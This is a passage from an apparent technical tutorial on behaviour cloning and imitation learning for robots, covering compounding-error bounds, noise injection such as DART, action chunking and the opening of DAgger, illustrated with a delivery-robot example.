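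A building usually has places where errors are easy to correct, places where they are hard to correct and places where they can't be corrected. Suppose the driver needs six decisions to correct a brush with the wall, 240 to bring the robot back after the lift doors close on it, and can do nothing after a fall in the stairwell, which loses 500 decisions on average. Because $u$ is a maximum, a single stairwell makes it very large for the whole route. Adding up the expected losses place by place is more informative. If ten decisions matter at the lift, ten matter at the stairwell and the other 980 are ordinary, an error rate of 0.001 gives an expected total of $5.9 + 2.4 + 5.0$, or about 13 lost decisions. The last term comes from a 1% chance of wrecking the robot on each delivery.

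A clone can be unsafe even when $u$ is small. The definition of $u$ assumes that the expert takes control after a mistake, but during a solo run the clone stays in control. If the robot catches a wheel on a doorframe, a driver backs up and tries again, but a clone that has never seen a caught wheel may keep pushing for the rest of the run, even though the driver could easily have corrected any one of its decisions. The $uT\varepsilon$ bound still holds, because such a clone has a high error rate in the states it reaches.

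### When longer runs cost nothing extra

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard explanation of why cloning fails on long tasks. In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra showed that the bound is too pessimistic for a large class of problems. If engineers train one network with the log loss, and that network can represent the expert exactly, the clone's shortfall relative to the expert need not grow with $T$, except through the scale of the reward.

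A simplified case shows why. Suppose that the driver always does the same thing in the same state, and that training chooses among a million candidate policies, one of which matches the driver exactly. A candidate with an error rate of 0.001 disagrees with the driver at least once in about 63% of 1,000-decision demonstrations. One disagreement rules it out, because a policy that gives the driver's action zero probability has infinite log loss. After 20 demonstrations, the chance that at least one of the million candidates with that error rate still fits the data is about 0.2%.

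More generally, a candidate that departs from the driver somewhere in a fraction $p$ of runs survives $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$. With $\lvert\Pi\rvert$ candidates, it follows that with 99% probability every survivor satisfies

$$p \le \frac{\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert + \ln 100}{n} .$$

For a million candidates and 1,000 demonstrations, $p$ is at most 1.8%. The formula does not include the horizon. A longer run gives the clone more opportunities to make a mistake, but each demonstration is also longer, so mistakes are more likely to be caught in training.

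This is consistent with the quadratic bound. The cost can grow with $T^2$ when $\varepsilon$ is fixed, but here $\varepsilon$ falls as runs get longer. If 1.8% of runs depart and each of those contains one disagreement, the error rate is about 1 in 54,000 decisions. With the same number of demonstrations, runs twice as long would halve that rate.

Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, summarize the general proof. Because the behaviour of the world doesn't depend on the policy, minimizing the log loss over decisions is the same as finding the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable. Standard statistics then limits the distance between the clone's distribution of runs and the expert's. If $R$ is the most reward that a run can earn, the clone's expected loss is at most of the order of

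$$R\,\frac{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert}{n}$$

for an expert who always acts the same way in the same state. If the robot earns one point for a delivered meal, $R$ is 1 and the length of the route drops out. If it earns up to one point per decision, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows linearly, simply because there is more to lose.

The result depends on several assumptions, and relaxing them changes the answer by different amounts.

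Learning is slower when the expert's choices vary at random. The bound becomes $R\sqrt{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert/n}$, so cutting the loss by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten times as many. This is another reason for operators to agree on a method before they start recording.

The policy also has to share its parameters across time steps, as an ordinary network does. Suppose engineers trained a separate policy for each of the 1,000 decisions, choosing each from a million candidates. The driver's action at decision 200 would then not help train the policy for decision 201. The number of possible combinations would be $(10^6)^{1000}$, its logarithm would be 1,000 times as large as for a single shared policy, and the robot would need roughly 1,000 times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee.

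The strongest assumption is that some policy in the class matches the expert. Engineers can't check this in practice, and it is false whenever the expert uses information the learner lacks.

Foster and colleagues tested their theory on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on the Atari game Beam Rider. They trained clones on runs of different lengths and rescaled the rewards so that the total available stayed the same. For a given number of demonstrations, the gap between clone and expert did not widen as the runs got longer. This is good evidence that a long horizon alone doesn't ruin a clone, but it comes from simulations in which the expert was another program whose policy the clone could represent.

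Even where the guarantee applies, it covers only how often the clone leaves the expert's path, not how serious each departure is. At twenty deliveries a day, a departure in 1.8% of runs means about one every three days, and each could be a brief pause or a turn towards the stairs.

### When no policy can match the expert

Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, tested what happens when the learner sees less than the expert. They trained experts with access to the full state of a simulator, then trained policies to imitate them from only the last three images. The tasks were a running walker, a walking dog and a walking humanoid, with 50 to 450 decisions per run. Even after adjusting for run length and the average error in predicting actions, they found that the policies fell further behind the experts as the runs got longer. The effect was strong for behaviour cloning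 and weaker for DAgger, in which the expert also labels the states that the learner reaches.

Song and colleagues contrast this with the tests by Foster's group and suggest that errors grow mainly because of *misspecification*, meaning that no policy in the class matches the expert, rather than because there are too few demonstrations. The comparison isn't controlled, since the two groups used different tasks, experts and observations. But the explanation fits a theoretical result in the same paper.

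In that result, each observation may mislead the learner about the true state with some small probability $\eta$. If the state changes so unpredictably that earlier observations don't help, then in some tasks every possible policy departs from the expert with a probability that grows in proportion to $\eta T$ until it reaches a constant. More demonstrations don't change this. If reflections on a wet floor mislead the delivery robot's camera once in 1,000 decisions, a typical run will contain about one such moment, however many deliveries the driver recorded.

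The loss is much smaller when the state changes predictably, because the learner can use earlier images to correct a misleading one. In the same theoretical model, an ideal copy of the expert then loses only about $\eta$ in total, however long the run. An empty gallery is close to this case, since the robot's position follows from its position and speed a moment earlier, but a gallery where a child may come round the corner at any time is closer to the unpredictable case.

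### Steering angles are never exactly right

Both the quadratic bound and its revision count how often the clone and the expert choose *different* actions. This makes sense for lift buttons, chess moves or words, but not for steering angles. If the driver steers at 4.2 degrees and the clone at 4.3, that counts as a disagreement, and they will probably disagree at nearly every other decision too. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that this problem is unavoidable. Even for simple curves without noise, a learner with $n$ examples can get within about $1/n$ of the right value on average, but in the worst case it will almost never match the value exactly, so the rate of disagreement stays at 1 and both bounds become useless.

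The natural alternative is to measure the *size* of the error and hope that small errors in the action cause small errors in the run. Control engineers have a condition that seems to guarantee it. A system is *exponentially stable* if the effects of any disturbance die away at a steady rate. For two runs with states $x, x'$ and actions $a, a'$, this means

$$\lVert x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\rVert \le C\rho^{t}\lVert x_1-x'_1\rVert+\sum_{j=1}^{t}C\rho^{\,t-j}\lVert a_j-a'_j\rVert ,$$

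with $C \ge 1$ and $\rho$ between 0 and 1. If $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, a steady error of 1 millimetre in every action never moves the state by more than 10 millimetres, even after a thousand decisions.

Yet Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a clone can fail badly in such a system. They construct a family of tasks in which the system is exponentially stable both on its own and under the expert's control, and the expert's policy is smooth and free of randomness. A learner can achieve a small error $e$ on the expert's states. But for any method that produces a smooth policy without memory, there is a task in the family on which the error in the clone's own runs is at least a constant times

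$$1.05^{T}e ,$$

until it reaches a fixed ceiling. The result still holds if the policy adds random noise, as long as the noise doesn't depend on the state. A factor of 1.05 per decision doubles an error about every 14 decisions. If nothing stopped it, 1 millimetre would become 13 centimetres after 100 decisions and 17 metres after 200.

The stability condition doesn't help because it compares two fixed sequences of actions, while a clone chooses each action based on the state it is in. An error in the state changes the clone's next action, which changes the next state. This feedback can make errors grow even when the world itself is stable.

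### Two worlds that look the same

The core of the proof is a pair of small systems that the demonstrations can't tell apart. The paper gives a general recipe, and the numbers below come from one choice of its parameter. The state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the learner controls a push on each, $a_x$ and $a_y$. In World 1,

$$x' = 1.2x + 0.3y + a_x, \qquad y' = -0.3x + 0.6y + a_y ,$$

and in World 2,

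$$x' = -0.95x + 0.3y + a_x, \qquad y' = 0.6y + a_y .$$

Each world has its own expert, who brings $x$ to zero in one step and lets $y$ shrink. The expert applies $a_x = -1.2x - 0.3y$ in World 1 and $a_x = 0.95x - 0.3y$ in World 2. The relevant demonstrations all start with $x = 0$ and stay there. When $x = 0$, both experts apply $a_x = -0.3y$, and both worlds respond in the same way. The demonstrations therefore show what to do about $y$ but never how an expert would correct an error in $x$.

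The clone still has to react to $x$ somehow. If its policy is smooth, its reaction to a small error is roughly proportional to the error, so its push is about $a_x = gx - 0.3y$ for some number $g$. Substituting this into the two worlds gives

$$x' = (1.2+g)\,x \quad\text{in World 1}, \qquad x' = (g-0.95)\,x \quad\text{in World 2}.$$

An error shrinks only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1. In World 1 this requires $g$ to be between −2.2 and −0.2, and in World 2 between −0.05 and 1.95, so no value works in both. The best compromise, $g = -0.125$, makes the error grow by 7.5% per decision in either world, which is about 1,400-fold over 100 decisions.

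Doing nothing would be safe because both worlds settle on their own. In World 1, a positive $x$ lowers $y$, which then pulls $x$ back down. But the clone has learned from the expert to cancel the influence of $y$ on $x$, which removes this natural correction. The expert can safely cancel that influence because it also corrects $x$ directly, but the demonstrations never show this direct correction.

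The full proof also needs something to cause the first error in $x$, so Simchowitz and colleagues add a second region of the state space where the expert's action follows a curve too irregular to learn exactly from $n$ demonstrations. The clone's small mistake there pushes it off the line, and the feedback then makes the error grow.

They then trained policies on a system of this kind. As a standard clone trained with squared error, its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling while its error in its own runs rose. Random pushes did better than every trained policy, because the system recovers from them by itself. Diffusion policies did better than the standard clone, and predicting short sequences of actions at once helped further.

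A policy that breaks the smoothness or memory conditions can sometimes stop small errors from growing. For example, suppose an error in a single coordinate grows by 10% per decision, and the learner doesn't know whether it also changes sign each time. A policy that alternates between the two possible corrections will make the right one by its second try. An error of 1 millimetre might grow to 2.2 millimetres after the wrong correction, but the next correction brings it to zero. A policy with memory can do the same by checking whether its first correction helped. Both methods are a form of trial and error, on a scale that usually does no harm.

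An engineer who knows how the system responds can, at least in principle, avoid the problem more directly by considering only policies that keep the system stable. The proof relies on the learner not knowing which of the two systems it is controlling, and a good simulator or a physical model of the robot can provide that information.

### Systems that fall over by themselves

Some systems amplify errors even when the controls are held fixed. A humanoid robot with its joints at a fixed angle tips over, and a hovering drone with fixed motor speeds drifts and tilts. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for unstable systems like these. In some tasks, the error grows at least like $2^T e$, again up to a ceiling, whatever kind of policy the learner uses. Letting the policy use memory, randomness or abrupt changes of action doesn't prevent this growth, and neither does changing the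 training algorithm, as long as the learner has only the demonstrations. If the error doubles with each decision, a tenth of a millimetre becomes about 10 centimetres after ten decisions.

The theorem applies only when the state has enough dimensions, because a learner can still avoid the problem in one dimension. For a run of 1,000 decisions, the theorem requires about 61 dimensions, which isn't many for a complicated robot. Xu and colleagues recorded 89 numbers about their robot's body, though that alone doesn't make laundry one of the hard cases.

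These tasks are extreme versions of the caught wheel. The expert keeps the system stable and could easily correct a small error if it took over, but the clone makes the error worse at every step.

Lazzati and colleagues also prove that errors can grow like $2^T$ for a clone that meets the usual standard of accuracy on the expert's states. Such theorems describe the worst task in a family, not a typical one. Cowling's best ball-in-basket clone usually succeeded at a task that takes hundreds of decisions at ordinary control rates, which would have been impossible if its errors had doubled at every decision.

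### Demonstrations that wobble

The two-worlds argument fails if the demonstrations include some values of $x$ other than zero. The recordings then show how the expert corrects an error in $x$, and the clone can learn to do the same. Simchowitz and colleagues turn this into a guarantee, which requires the expert to keep the system stable and the demonstrated states to be *well spread*. This means that at each step after the first, the states vary in every direction, their probability density doesn't change too abruptly, and few of them lie near the edge of the region they cover.

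If these conditions hold, the clone is smooth, and its error on the demonstrations is small enough, then the error in its own runs is at most a multiple of its total error on the demonstrations, plus a term for states near the edge. The multiple grows in proportion to $T$ and also with the number of dimensions, but not exponentially. It is larger when the expert takes longer to bring the system back. The system itself no longer has to be stable, so the guarantee also covers robots that would fall over by themselves.

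An expert's demonstrations can therefore be too precise. If the driver keeps the delivery robot exactly in the middle of the gallery on every trip, the recordings contain almost no information about what to do 10 centimetres to the left. A driver who drifts slightly and steers back gives the clone better training data. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies how to get the same effect deliberately by adding noise while the expert demonstrates.

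### Rounding the actions

Another approach is to return to the steering bins from the pram example, which give the clone a finite list of actions. Simchowitz and colleagues caution that the rounding error can itself grow exponentially. Cao and Xie work out conditions under which it doesn't. For an expert whose rounded actions vary at random, in a system that stays exponentially stable around the expert's runs, they bound the clone's loss by a constant times

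$$T\sqrt{\frac{\log\lvert\Pi\rvert}{n}} + T^2 q ,$$

where $q$ is the average rounding error and each decision can earn up to one point. More demonstrations reduce the first term, but only finer bins reduce the second.

The policy must also be likely to choose exactly the same action in two nearly identical states. Ordinary smoothness requires only similar actions. A policy that picks among bins at random can meet the stricter condition by shifting its probabilities gradually as the state changes. For a deterministic expert, Cao and Xie use a looser version that ignores small differences between actions, and fixed bins can satisfy it.

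The choice of bins matters. Some robot policies use a learned codebook of typical actions instead of evenly spaced bins. Cao and Xie construct a stable system in which such a codebook has a tiny average rounding error on the demonstrations, but a policy that uses it loses a constant amount at every step, even with unlimited data. The codebook is accurate on the expert's path but abruptly becomes wrong right beside it. They recommend simple bins, particularly for copying an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation.

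### Which result applies to which task

An engineer can narrow down how fast small errors will grow by asking whether the set of actions is finite, whether the network can match the expert, and whether the demonstrations include small errors and their corrections.

| Task | Growth of the extra cost with the length of the run |
|---|---|
| Finite list of actions; only the error rate on the expert's states is known | Up to $T^2\varepsilon$ |
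| Finite list of actions; error rate known on the learner's own states; expert can repair any mistake for at most $u$ | Up to $uT\varepsilon$ |
| Finite list of actions; one network, trained with log loss, that can match the expert | None beyond the scale of the reward |
| Expert uses information that the learner lacks, in an unpredictable world | Departures can grow like $\eta T$, whatever the number of demonstrations |
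| Continuous actions; stable system; demonstrations keep to a narrow path; smooth clone without memory | At least $1.05^T$ in the worst case |
| Continuous actions; unstable system; demonstrations keep to a narrow path | At least $2^T$ in the worst case, for any policy |
| Continuous actions; well-spread demonstrations; expert keeps the system stable; smooth clone | At most about $T$ times the total error on the demonstrations |
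| Continuous actions rounded to fixed bins; stable system; strictly smooth policy | Rounding adds up to about $T^2q$ |

One robot can belong in several rows. When the delivery robot chooses a lift button, it picks from a short list using a clearly visible display, and the length of the route hardly matters. Steering along the gallery is a continuous task. A wheeled robot that is 5 centimetres too far to the left keeps that offset until it steers back. It neither recovers by itself nor falls over, so strictly speaking neither of the exponential results describes it. Whether its errors stay small depends mainly on whether the driver's recordings include such offsets. At the stairwell, the rate of growth is almost irrelevant, because a single large enough error can send the robot down the stairs.

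If the table doesn't settle the question, the engineer can measure the growth directly by comparing runs of 50, 100, 200 and 400 decisions, much as Song and colleagues did. If doubling the length doubles the extra cost, the errors are probably staying separate. If it quadruples the extra cost, early mistakes are making the rest of the run worse. If the robot's distance from the intended path doubles every few seconds, the clone's errors are causing larger errors, and the engineer should stop the test. The clone has to drive by itself in these tests, so the engineer should run them in the empty hall on the ground floor.

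## Teaching recovery before the learner is allowed to act

Recordings of a careful driver contain few corrections for a clone to learn from. An engineer can add some without letting the clone drive, either by altering the recordings or by disturbing the driver. The engineer can also leave the data alone and have the clone choose several consecutive actions at once, so that it reacts less often to its own errors.

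### Shifted images

ALVINN was a neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. It received a 30-by-32-pixel image and chose a steering direction. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how it learned while a person drove. The person kept to the middle of the road, so the recordings included no examples of steering back after drifting away from it.

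Pomerleau's program therefore made 14 extra versions of each image, shifted and rotated as if the van were as much as 1.25 metres to one side and pointing as much as 6 degrees off course. To label each version, the program assumed that the driver was heading for a point a fixed distance ahead and calculated the steering that would bring the displaced van to the same point. Suppose the delivery robot's driver is aiming 1.5 metres ahead, and the program shifts the image as if the robot were 10 centimetres too far to the left. The new steering label is about 4 degrees further to the right.

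After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, the network could steer the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on. It drove for up to half a mile at a time, until it reached a dead end or a difficult intersection.

The method works because a road is roughly flat. Given the camera's height and angle, the program can calculate where each patch of ground would appear from a different position. A pram stands up from the ground, so the same calculation would distort it. A displaced robot gripper may also touch different things, and shifting the image can't reproduce that.

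### Disturbing the driver

The alternative is to displace the real robot while the expert drives. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) does this by adding random noise to the expert's controls during recording. The robot veers slightly even when the driver holds the stick straight, and the driver steers back, so the recording contains a real correction with real camera images.

The noise should resemble the clone's errors, but the clone doesn't exist until the recordings are finished. DART deals with this in rounds. The expert records some demonstrations, the engineer trains a temporary clone $\hat\pi$, and a program compares its actions with those of the expert $\pi^*$ in the recorded states:

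$$\hat{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)\big(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\big)^{\top}.$$

With several joints, this matrix also captures which joints tend to err together. The expert then records more demonstrations with random noise of covariance

$$\Sigma = \frac{\alpha}{T\,\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}\,\hat\Sigma ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the engineer's guess at the finished clone's total squared error over a run. If the delivery robot's temporary clone typically misses the driver's steering by 2 degrees, $\hat\Sigma$ is 4. An engineer who expects the squared error to triple once the clone drives by itself would set the noise variance to 12, which is a standard deviation of about 3.5 degrees.

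Laskey and colleagues tested DART on four simulated walking and running robots, with a trained program as the expert. DART performed as well as DAgger, in which the learner acts during training. On the humanoid, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5%, while the policies DAgger ran received over 80% less reward than the expert.

Four people also taught a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Each person recorded 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more under each condition. Plain cloning succeeded in 49% of trials and DART in 79%. Doubling the noise variance reduced success to 72%, perhaps because it made the robot too hard for people to control. DART's theory assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert acts, which may be false for a person holding a joystick.

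*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, by Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, explains why such noise can prevent exponential error growth. If the expert keeps the system stable and everything responds smoothly, the squared error in the clone's own runs is at most of the order of

$$\frac{T}{\sigma^2}\times\text{(squared error on the training data)},$$

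where $\sigma$ is the largest disturbance per decision. Larger noise therefore improves the guarantee, up to a limit that depends on how smooth the system is. Like the guarantee for well-spread demonstrations, this one covers unstable robots, but the noise doesn't have to push the robot in every possible direction. The clone's errors enter through the same controls as the noise, so the noise pushes furthest in the directions in which those errors would grow fastest.

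The guarantee depends on two details of the recording. First, the robot must execute the disturbed command, but the label must be the expert's original command. When Zhang and colleagues used the disturbed commands as labels on a simulated running robot, training failed badly. Second, the data must include undisturbed runs. Pushes to the left and right don't cancel exactly in a nonlinear system, so disturbed runs can drift away from the normal path, and a clone trained only on them may learn that path poorly.

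Zhang and colleagues needed only one round of recording, with equal noise on every control, to match DAgger and DART on the running robot. Laskey and colleagues had found that untuned noise worked badly. The amount of noise may explain the disagreement, since Laskey's group used a standard deviation of 1 on every control, whereas Zhang's group considered 0.4 sizable on a scale from −1 to 1.

### How much noise is safe near the stairwell

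Disturbing the driver creates a small risk that ordinary recording doesn't have. The stability condition from the previous section gives a way to limit it. If the robot is exponentially stable *with the driver steering*, disturbances of at most $\sigma$ per decision can't move it further from its undisturbed path than

$$\frac{C\sigma}{1-\rho}.$$

The engineer can estimate $C$ and $\rho$ in the empty hall by pushing the robot 10 centimetres off its line and watching the driver steer it back. Suppose the offset shrinks by a tenth at each decision, without growing first. Then $C = 1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, as in the previous section's example, and the largest drift is ten times the noise per decision. If the robot normally passes 30 centimetres from the edge of the stairs and the engineer wants to keep 10 centimetres in reserve, the noise may shift it sideways by at most 2 centimetres per decision.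 A driver who looks away for two seconds misses four decisions, which could add 8 centimetres of drift, most of the reserve.

This calculation holds only if the noise has a hard limit, and the Gaussian noise that DART uses has none. Fifty trips with ten decisions each beside the stairwell would include, on average, more than one disturbance larger than three standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues instead draw noise from a ball of fixed radius, which is safer here.

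The safe amount of noise may also be too small to be useful. If the clone's errors shift it by 5 centimetres per decision, practice with 2-centimetre disturbances won't prepare it to pass the stairs. The driver could practise with larger disturbances in the hall, beside an outline of the stairwell taped to the floor, but tape looks different from a real drop. Switching the noise off near the stairs protects the robot during recording but leaves the clone without corrections where it most needs them. If the clone's errors are larger than the safe noise, it isn't ready to drive near the stairs.

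### Adding the noise afterwards

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) adds noise to the recordings of expert takeovers rather than to the expert's controls. The learner does act during training, but only in simulation, where it moves a robot arm through a cluttered space. The expert is a planning program that takes over when the arm is about to collide or has stalled.

A program first compares the policy's predicted actions with the expert's along each recording, as DART does, to estimate which errors tend to occur together. Wang and Kantor then estimate the size of these errors in simulation by mixing the policy with the expert, because a policy running alone may take a different but equally valid route, which would distort the estimate. They add noise to the expert's action and have the diffusion policy remove it, which pulls the action towards what the policy would have done.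 They repeat this with 13 amounts of noise, measure how far the arm settles from the recording each time, and extrapolate to the policy acting alone. Finally, the program places the arm at positions around the recorded path and calculates a smooth path back from each, much as Pomerleau's program calculated new steering labels.

On a simulated flat arm with three links, plain cloning succeeded in 68.0% of trials. Training on the takeovers raised this to 79.9% after one round and 87.3% after five. Adding the calibrated noise raised these figures to 82.0% and 89.3%. Over the five rounds, the noise improved success by an average of 2.8 percentage points, about as much as the best fixed noise level, which the researchers could identify only by testing several. In a photorealistic simulation of reaching for an engine lever, success after one round was 68.8% with the noise and 57.4% without it,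 but the results varied so much between training runs that the size of the gain is uncertain.

The best amount of noise shrank as the policy improved. In the first round it was 8 to 16 times the arm's typical movement per step, and by the fourth it was 2 to 4 times. Noise tuned once for an early clone will probably be too large for later ones.

### Choosing several actions at once

An *action chunk* is a short sequence of actions that the policy predicts from one observation and then executes without taking a new observation. Nearly all recent large robot policies use chunks, which is surprising because a robot that observes less often should be worse at correcting its errors.

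Lazzati and colleagues show how looking less often can help. Let $d$ be the distance between the clone's state and the expert's. Assume that a difference of $d$ in the state changes the chosen action by at most $d$, and that the next state differs by at most the difference in state plus the difference in action. A policy that chooses one action at a time, with an error of $\varepsilon$, then has

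$$d' \le d + (d+\varepsilon) = 2d + \varepsilon ,$$

so the distance can double at every decision. With a chunk of $k$ actions, the policy bases all of them on the state at the start. Each action is off by at most $d+\varepsilon$, so after the whole chunk

$$d' \le d + k(d+\varepsilon) = (k+1)\,d + k\varepsilon .$$

The distance grows by a factor of up to $k+1$ per chunk, but a run has only $T/k$ chunks. The worst-case growth falls from $2^T$ to $(k+1)^{T/k}$. For a run of 20 decisions:

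| Actions per chunk | Worst-case growth of an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 59,049 |
| 5 | 1,296 |
| 10 | 121 |
| 20 | 21 |

These factors are for the worst system that meets the assumptions. If each command is instead a target position for the robot, so the next state is roughly the action itself, the bounds grow only like $T^2$ for single actions and $T^2/k$ for chunks. The comparison also assumes that $\varepsilon$ is the same for every action in the chunk. This is plausible for a robot arm reaching for a cup on an empty table, but not for a delivery robot in a gallery where a child may appear.

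Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bound for a *delayed policy*, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on the observation from $k$ steps ago. An older observation looks more like the demonstrations because the clone had had less time to drift. They conclude that chunks reduce the growth of errors by relying on older observations, not by reducing the number of decisions.

### Why chunks help in practice

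Researchers had three main explanations for why chunks work: they reproduce the smooth, connected movements of human experts, they reduce the number of decisions in which errors can compound, and predicting several actions teaches the network more useful features of the image. Lazzati and colleagues tested these against delayed policies, which neither commit to a sequence nor make fewer decisions.

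On Libero-90, a benchmark of 90 simulated tasks, the delayed policies did slightly better than the chunking policies. Training on chunks improved the network when it executed only the first action, but a network trained directly to predict delayed actions did just as well as one trained on chunks and run with a delay.

Part of the benefit comes from handling pauses in human demonstrations. In one Libero task, people stopped for several steps after reaching a drawer handle, perhaps to check their grip. The image hardly changed during the pause, so a policy could not determine from the current image alone when to start pulling. A delayed policy can base that decision on an image from before the pause. But chunks also helped on tasks where a single-action policy predicted the expert's actions just as well, so pauses don't explain the whole benefit.

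Delay alone did not perform as well as chunks on Robomimic, which is another simulated benchmark, and generally did not on three real-arm tasks either. The random-delay column below comes from a further test.

| Task | Single actions | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Robomimic, moving a can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
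| Robomimic, square nut | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic, hanging up a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Lazzati and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to *implicit ensembling*. An ensemble is a group of models whose combined predictions are usually more reliable than a single member's. A network trained on chunks of 20 learns to predict the same action separately from the current image and from each of the 19 before it. In effect, it contains 20 predictors, and executing chunks uses many of them in turn.

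To test this, they chose a delay at random at every step. In simulation, this recovered most of the advantage of chunks, and on the real arm it matched or exceeded them. Using several separately trained networks helped more, raising success on the tool-hanging task to 87.6%. But averaging the predictions, as many ensembles do, achieved only 42.2% on that task, although the averages predicted the expert's actions more accurately than ordinary chunks did across the Robomimic tasks. The random choice itself seems to matter, and the ensemble explanation doesn't fully account for why.

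Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation based on stability. In the two-worlds example, errors grew because the clone reacted to them in the wrong way. The clone doesn't react while the robot carries out a chunk, so if the robot settles by itself, the error dies away before the policy gets its next observation. Their theory predicts that chunks should fail on systems that don't settle, and chunks did ruin performance on the simulated running robot. Under the theory, chunking helps only if the robot executes several of the predicted actions, because using only the first leaves the harmful reaction in place.

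*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested how often errors die away by adding a small error to one action in each of many states across twelve simulated tasks. Most of the measured effects were too small or too uncertain to classify. Among the rest, errors grew more often than they shrank, and giving the policy a new observation at every step seldom turned growth into clear recovery. These results weaken the stability explanation for ordinary manipulation tasks. They also suggest that neither action chunking nor frequent observation can replace training on disturbances.

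In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that action chunks mainly compensate for a policy's lack of memory. They trained policies that saw only two recent images on demonstrations from scripted experts with and without memory. On four simulated tasks, executing one action at a time generally worked best when the expert had no memory. On the one task where they made the comparison, reducing compounding errors with expert corrections had a much smaller effect than removing the expert's memory. Long chunks no longer helped when policies received a long enough history.

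Lazzati and colleagues agree that human memory and pauses matter, but they found little relation between how strongly a task's demonstrations depended on the past and how much chunks improved success. They also report that policies with long histories usually perform poorly, which fits the copycat problem. Zeng and colleagues use a modified network and at least 200 demonstrations, so their remedy may need more data or a better architecture than most projects have. An engineer with a short-memory policy should probably still try chunks and test several chunk lengths.

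The duration of a committed action sequence matters more than the number of actions in it. At 20 decisions a second, ten actions last half a second. The delivery robot makes two decisions a second, so ten actions would last five seconds, during which it could roll 7.5 metres without responding to new observations. A delayed policy has a similar problem because it responds to a child only after the delay. The delivery robot would need faster control and much shorter commitments, particularly near the stairs.

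### Errors that nobody anticipated

Pomerleau trained ALVINN in one direction along a poorly marked dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction but swerved from side to side on the way back, because it had learned to steer mainly by the ditch, which was now on the left. The 14 altered images per frame didn't help, because they changed the van's position and angle but kept the ditch on the same side. An earlier version had trained on artificial images of gently curving roads, and *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* reports that a sharper real curve confused it.

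Noise in the controls has a similar limit. The clone learns to recover from slightly wrong steering, but the noise will rarely cause the lift doors to close on the robot or a wheel to catch on a doorframe. Wang and Kantor's calibration uses the policy's own errors, but it measures them only around recorded paths, so it can't show what the policy would do in places the recordings don't cover. Chunks add no recovery examples.

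The driver can stage such a failure, for instance by catching the wheel on purpose and then backing up. Doing this ten times in different doorways would probably teach the clone more about caught wheels than any amount of steering noise. But the engineer first has to know that wheels get caught, and a driver who always gets through the doorway cleanly may never discover that they do.

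## Having the expert label the states the learner reaches

The simplest way to find out that the robot's wheels catch on doorframes is to let the clone drive through some doorways. An expert can then label each moment with what the robot should have done, and the engineer can train the clone on those labels. Ross and colleagues introduced this method in 2011 and called it DAgger, short for *dataset aggregation*.

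### The algorithm

1. The expert performs the task, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recordings by behaviour cloning.
2. The current policy performs the task while a recorder stores every state it reaches.
3. The expert gives the correct action for each of those states. The robot does not carry out these actions, which serve only as labels.
4. The engineer adds the new states and labels to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
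5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for $N$ rounds, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Suppose the delivery robot catches a wheel on the doorframe and pushes against it for 20 decisions. The driver watches the recording and labels each of the 20 images with a speed and steering angle for backing out. The next policy trains on these examples together with the original recordings, so it can learn to free the wheel without forgetting how to drive along the gallery. If the new policy fails somewhere else, the driver labels the images from there in the next round. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same cycle to language-model agents.

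In the general version of DAgger, the expert also does some of the driving. At each decision in round $i$, the robot carries out the expert's action with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner's action otherwise:

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i .$$

The expert labels every state, whether the expert or the learner is acting. Early policies tend to get stuck or wander into places that no later policy will visit, and a few expert actions can move the run along. *CALM* (2026), which trains a robot arm in simulation to lift oversized objects, sets the expert's share of actions to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 over three rounds.

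The expert's share of the decisions, $\beta$, has to shrink towards zero, because otherwise the data come from runs in which the expert helped the robot. Even with $\beta = 0.01$, the driver makes about ten of the 1,000 decisions in a delivery, so the learner completes hardly any run alone. Ross and colleagues prove that the mixed runs reliably resemble the learner's own runs only when $\beta$ is well below $1/T$, which is 1/1,000 here. If $\beta$ starts at 1 and halves every round, it falls below 1/1,000 in round 11. If it shrinks by 10% every round, it does so in round 67.

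Mixing the expert's actions with the learner's does not make practice safe, because who acts is chosen at random, regardless of where the robot is. With $\beta = 0.5$, the learner has a one-in-eight chance of making three particular decisions in a row beside the stairwell.

### The guarantee

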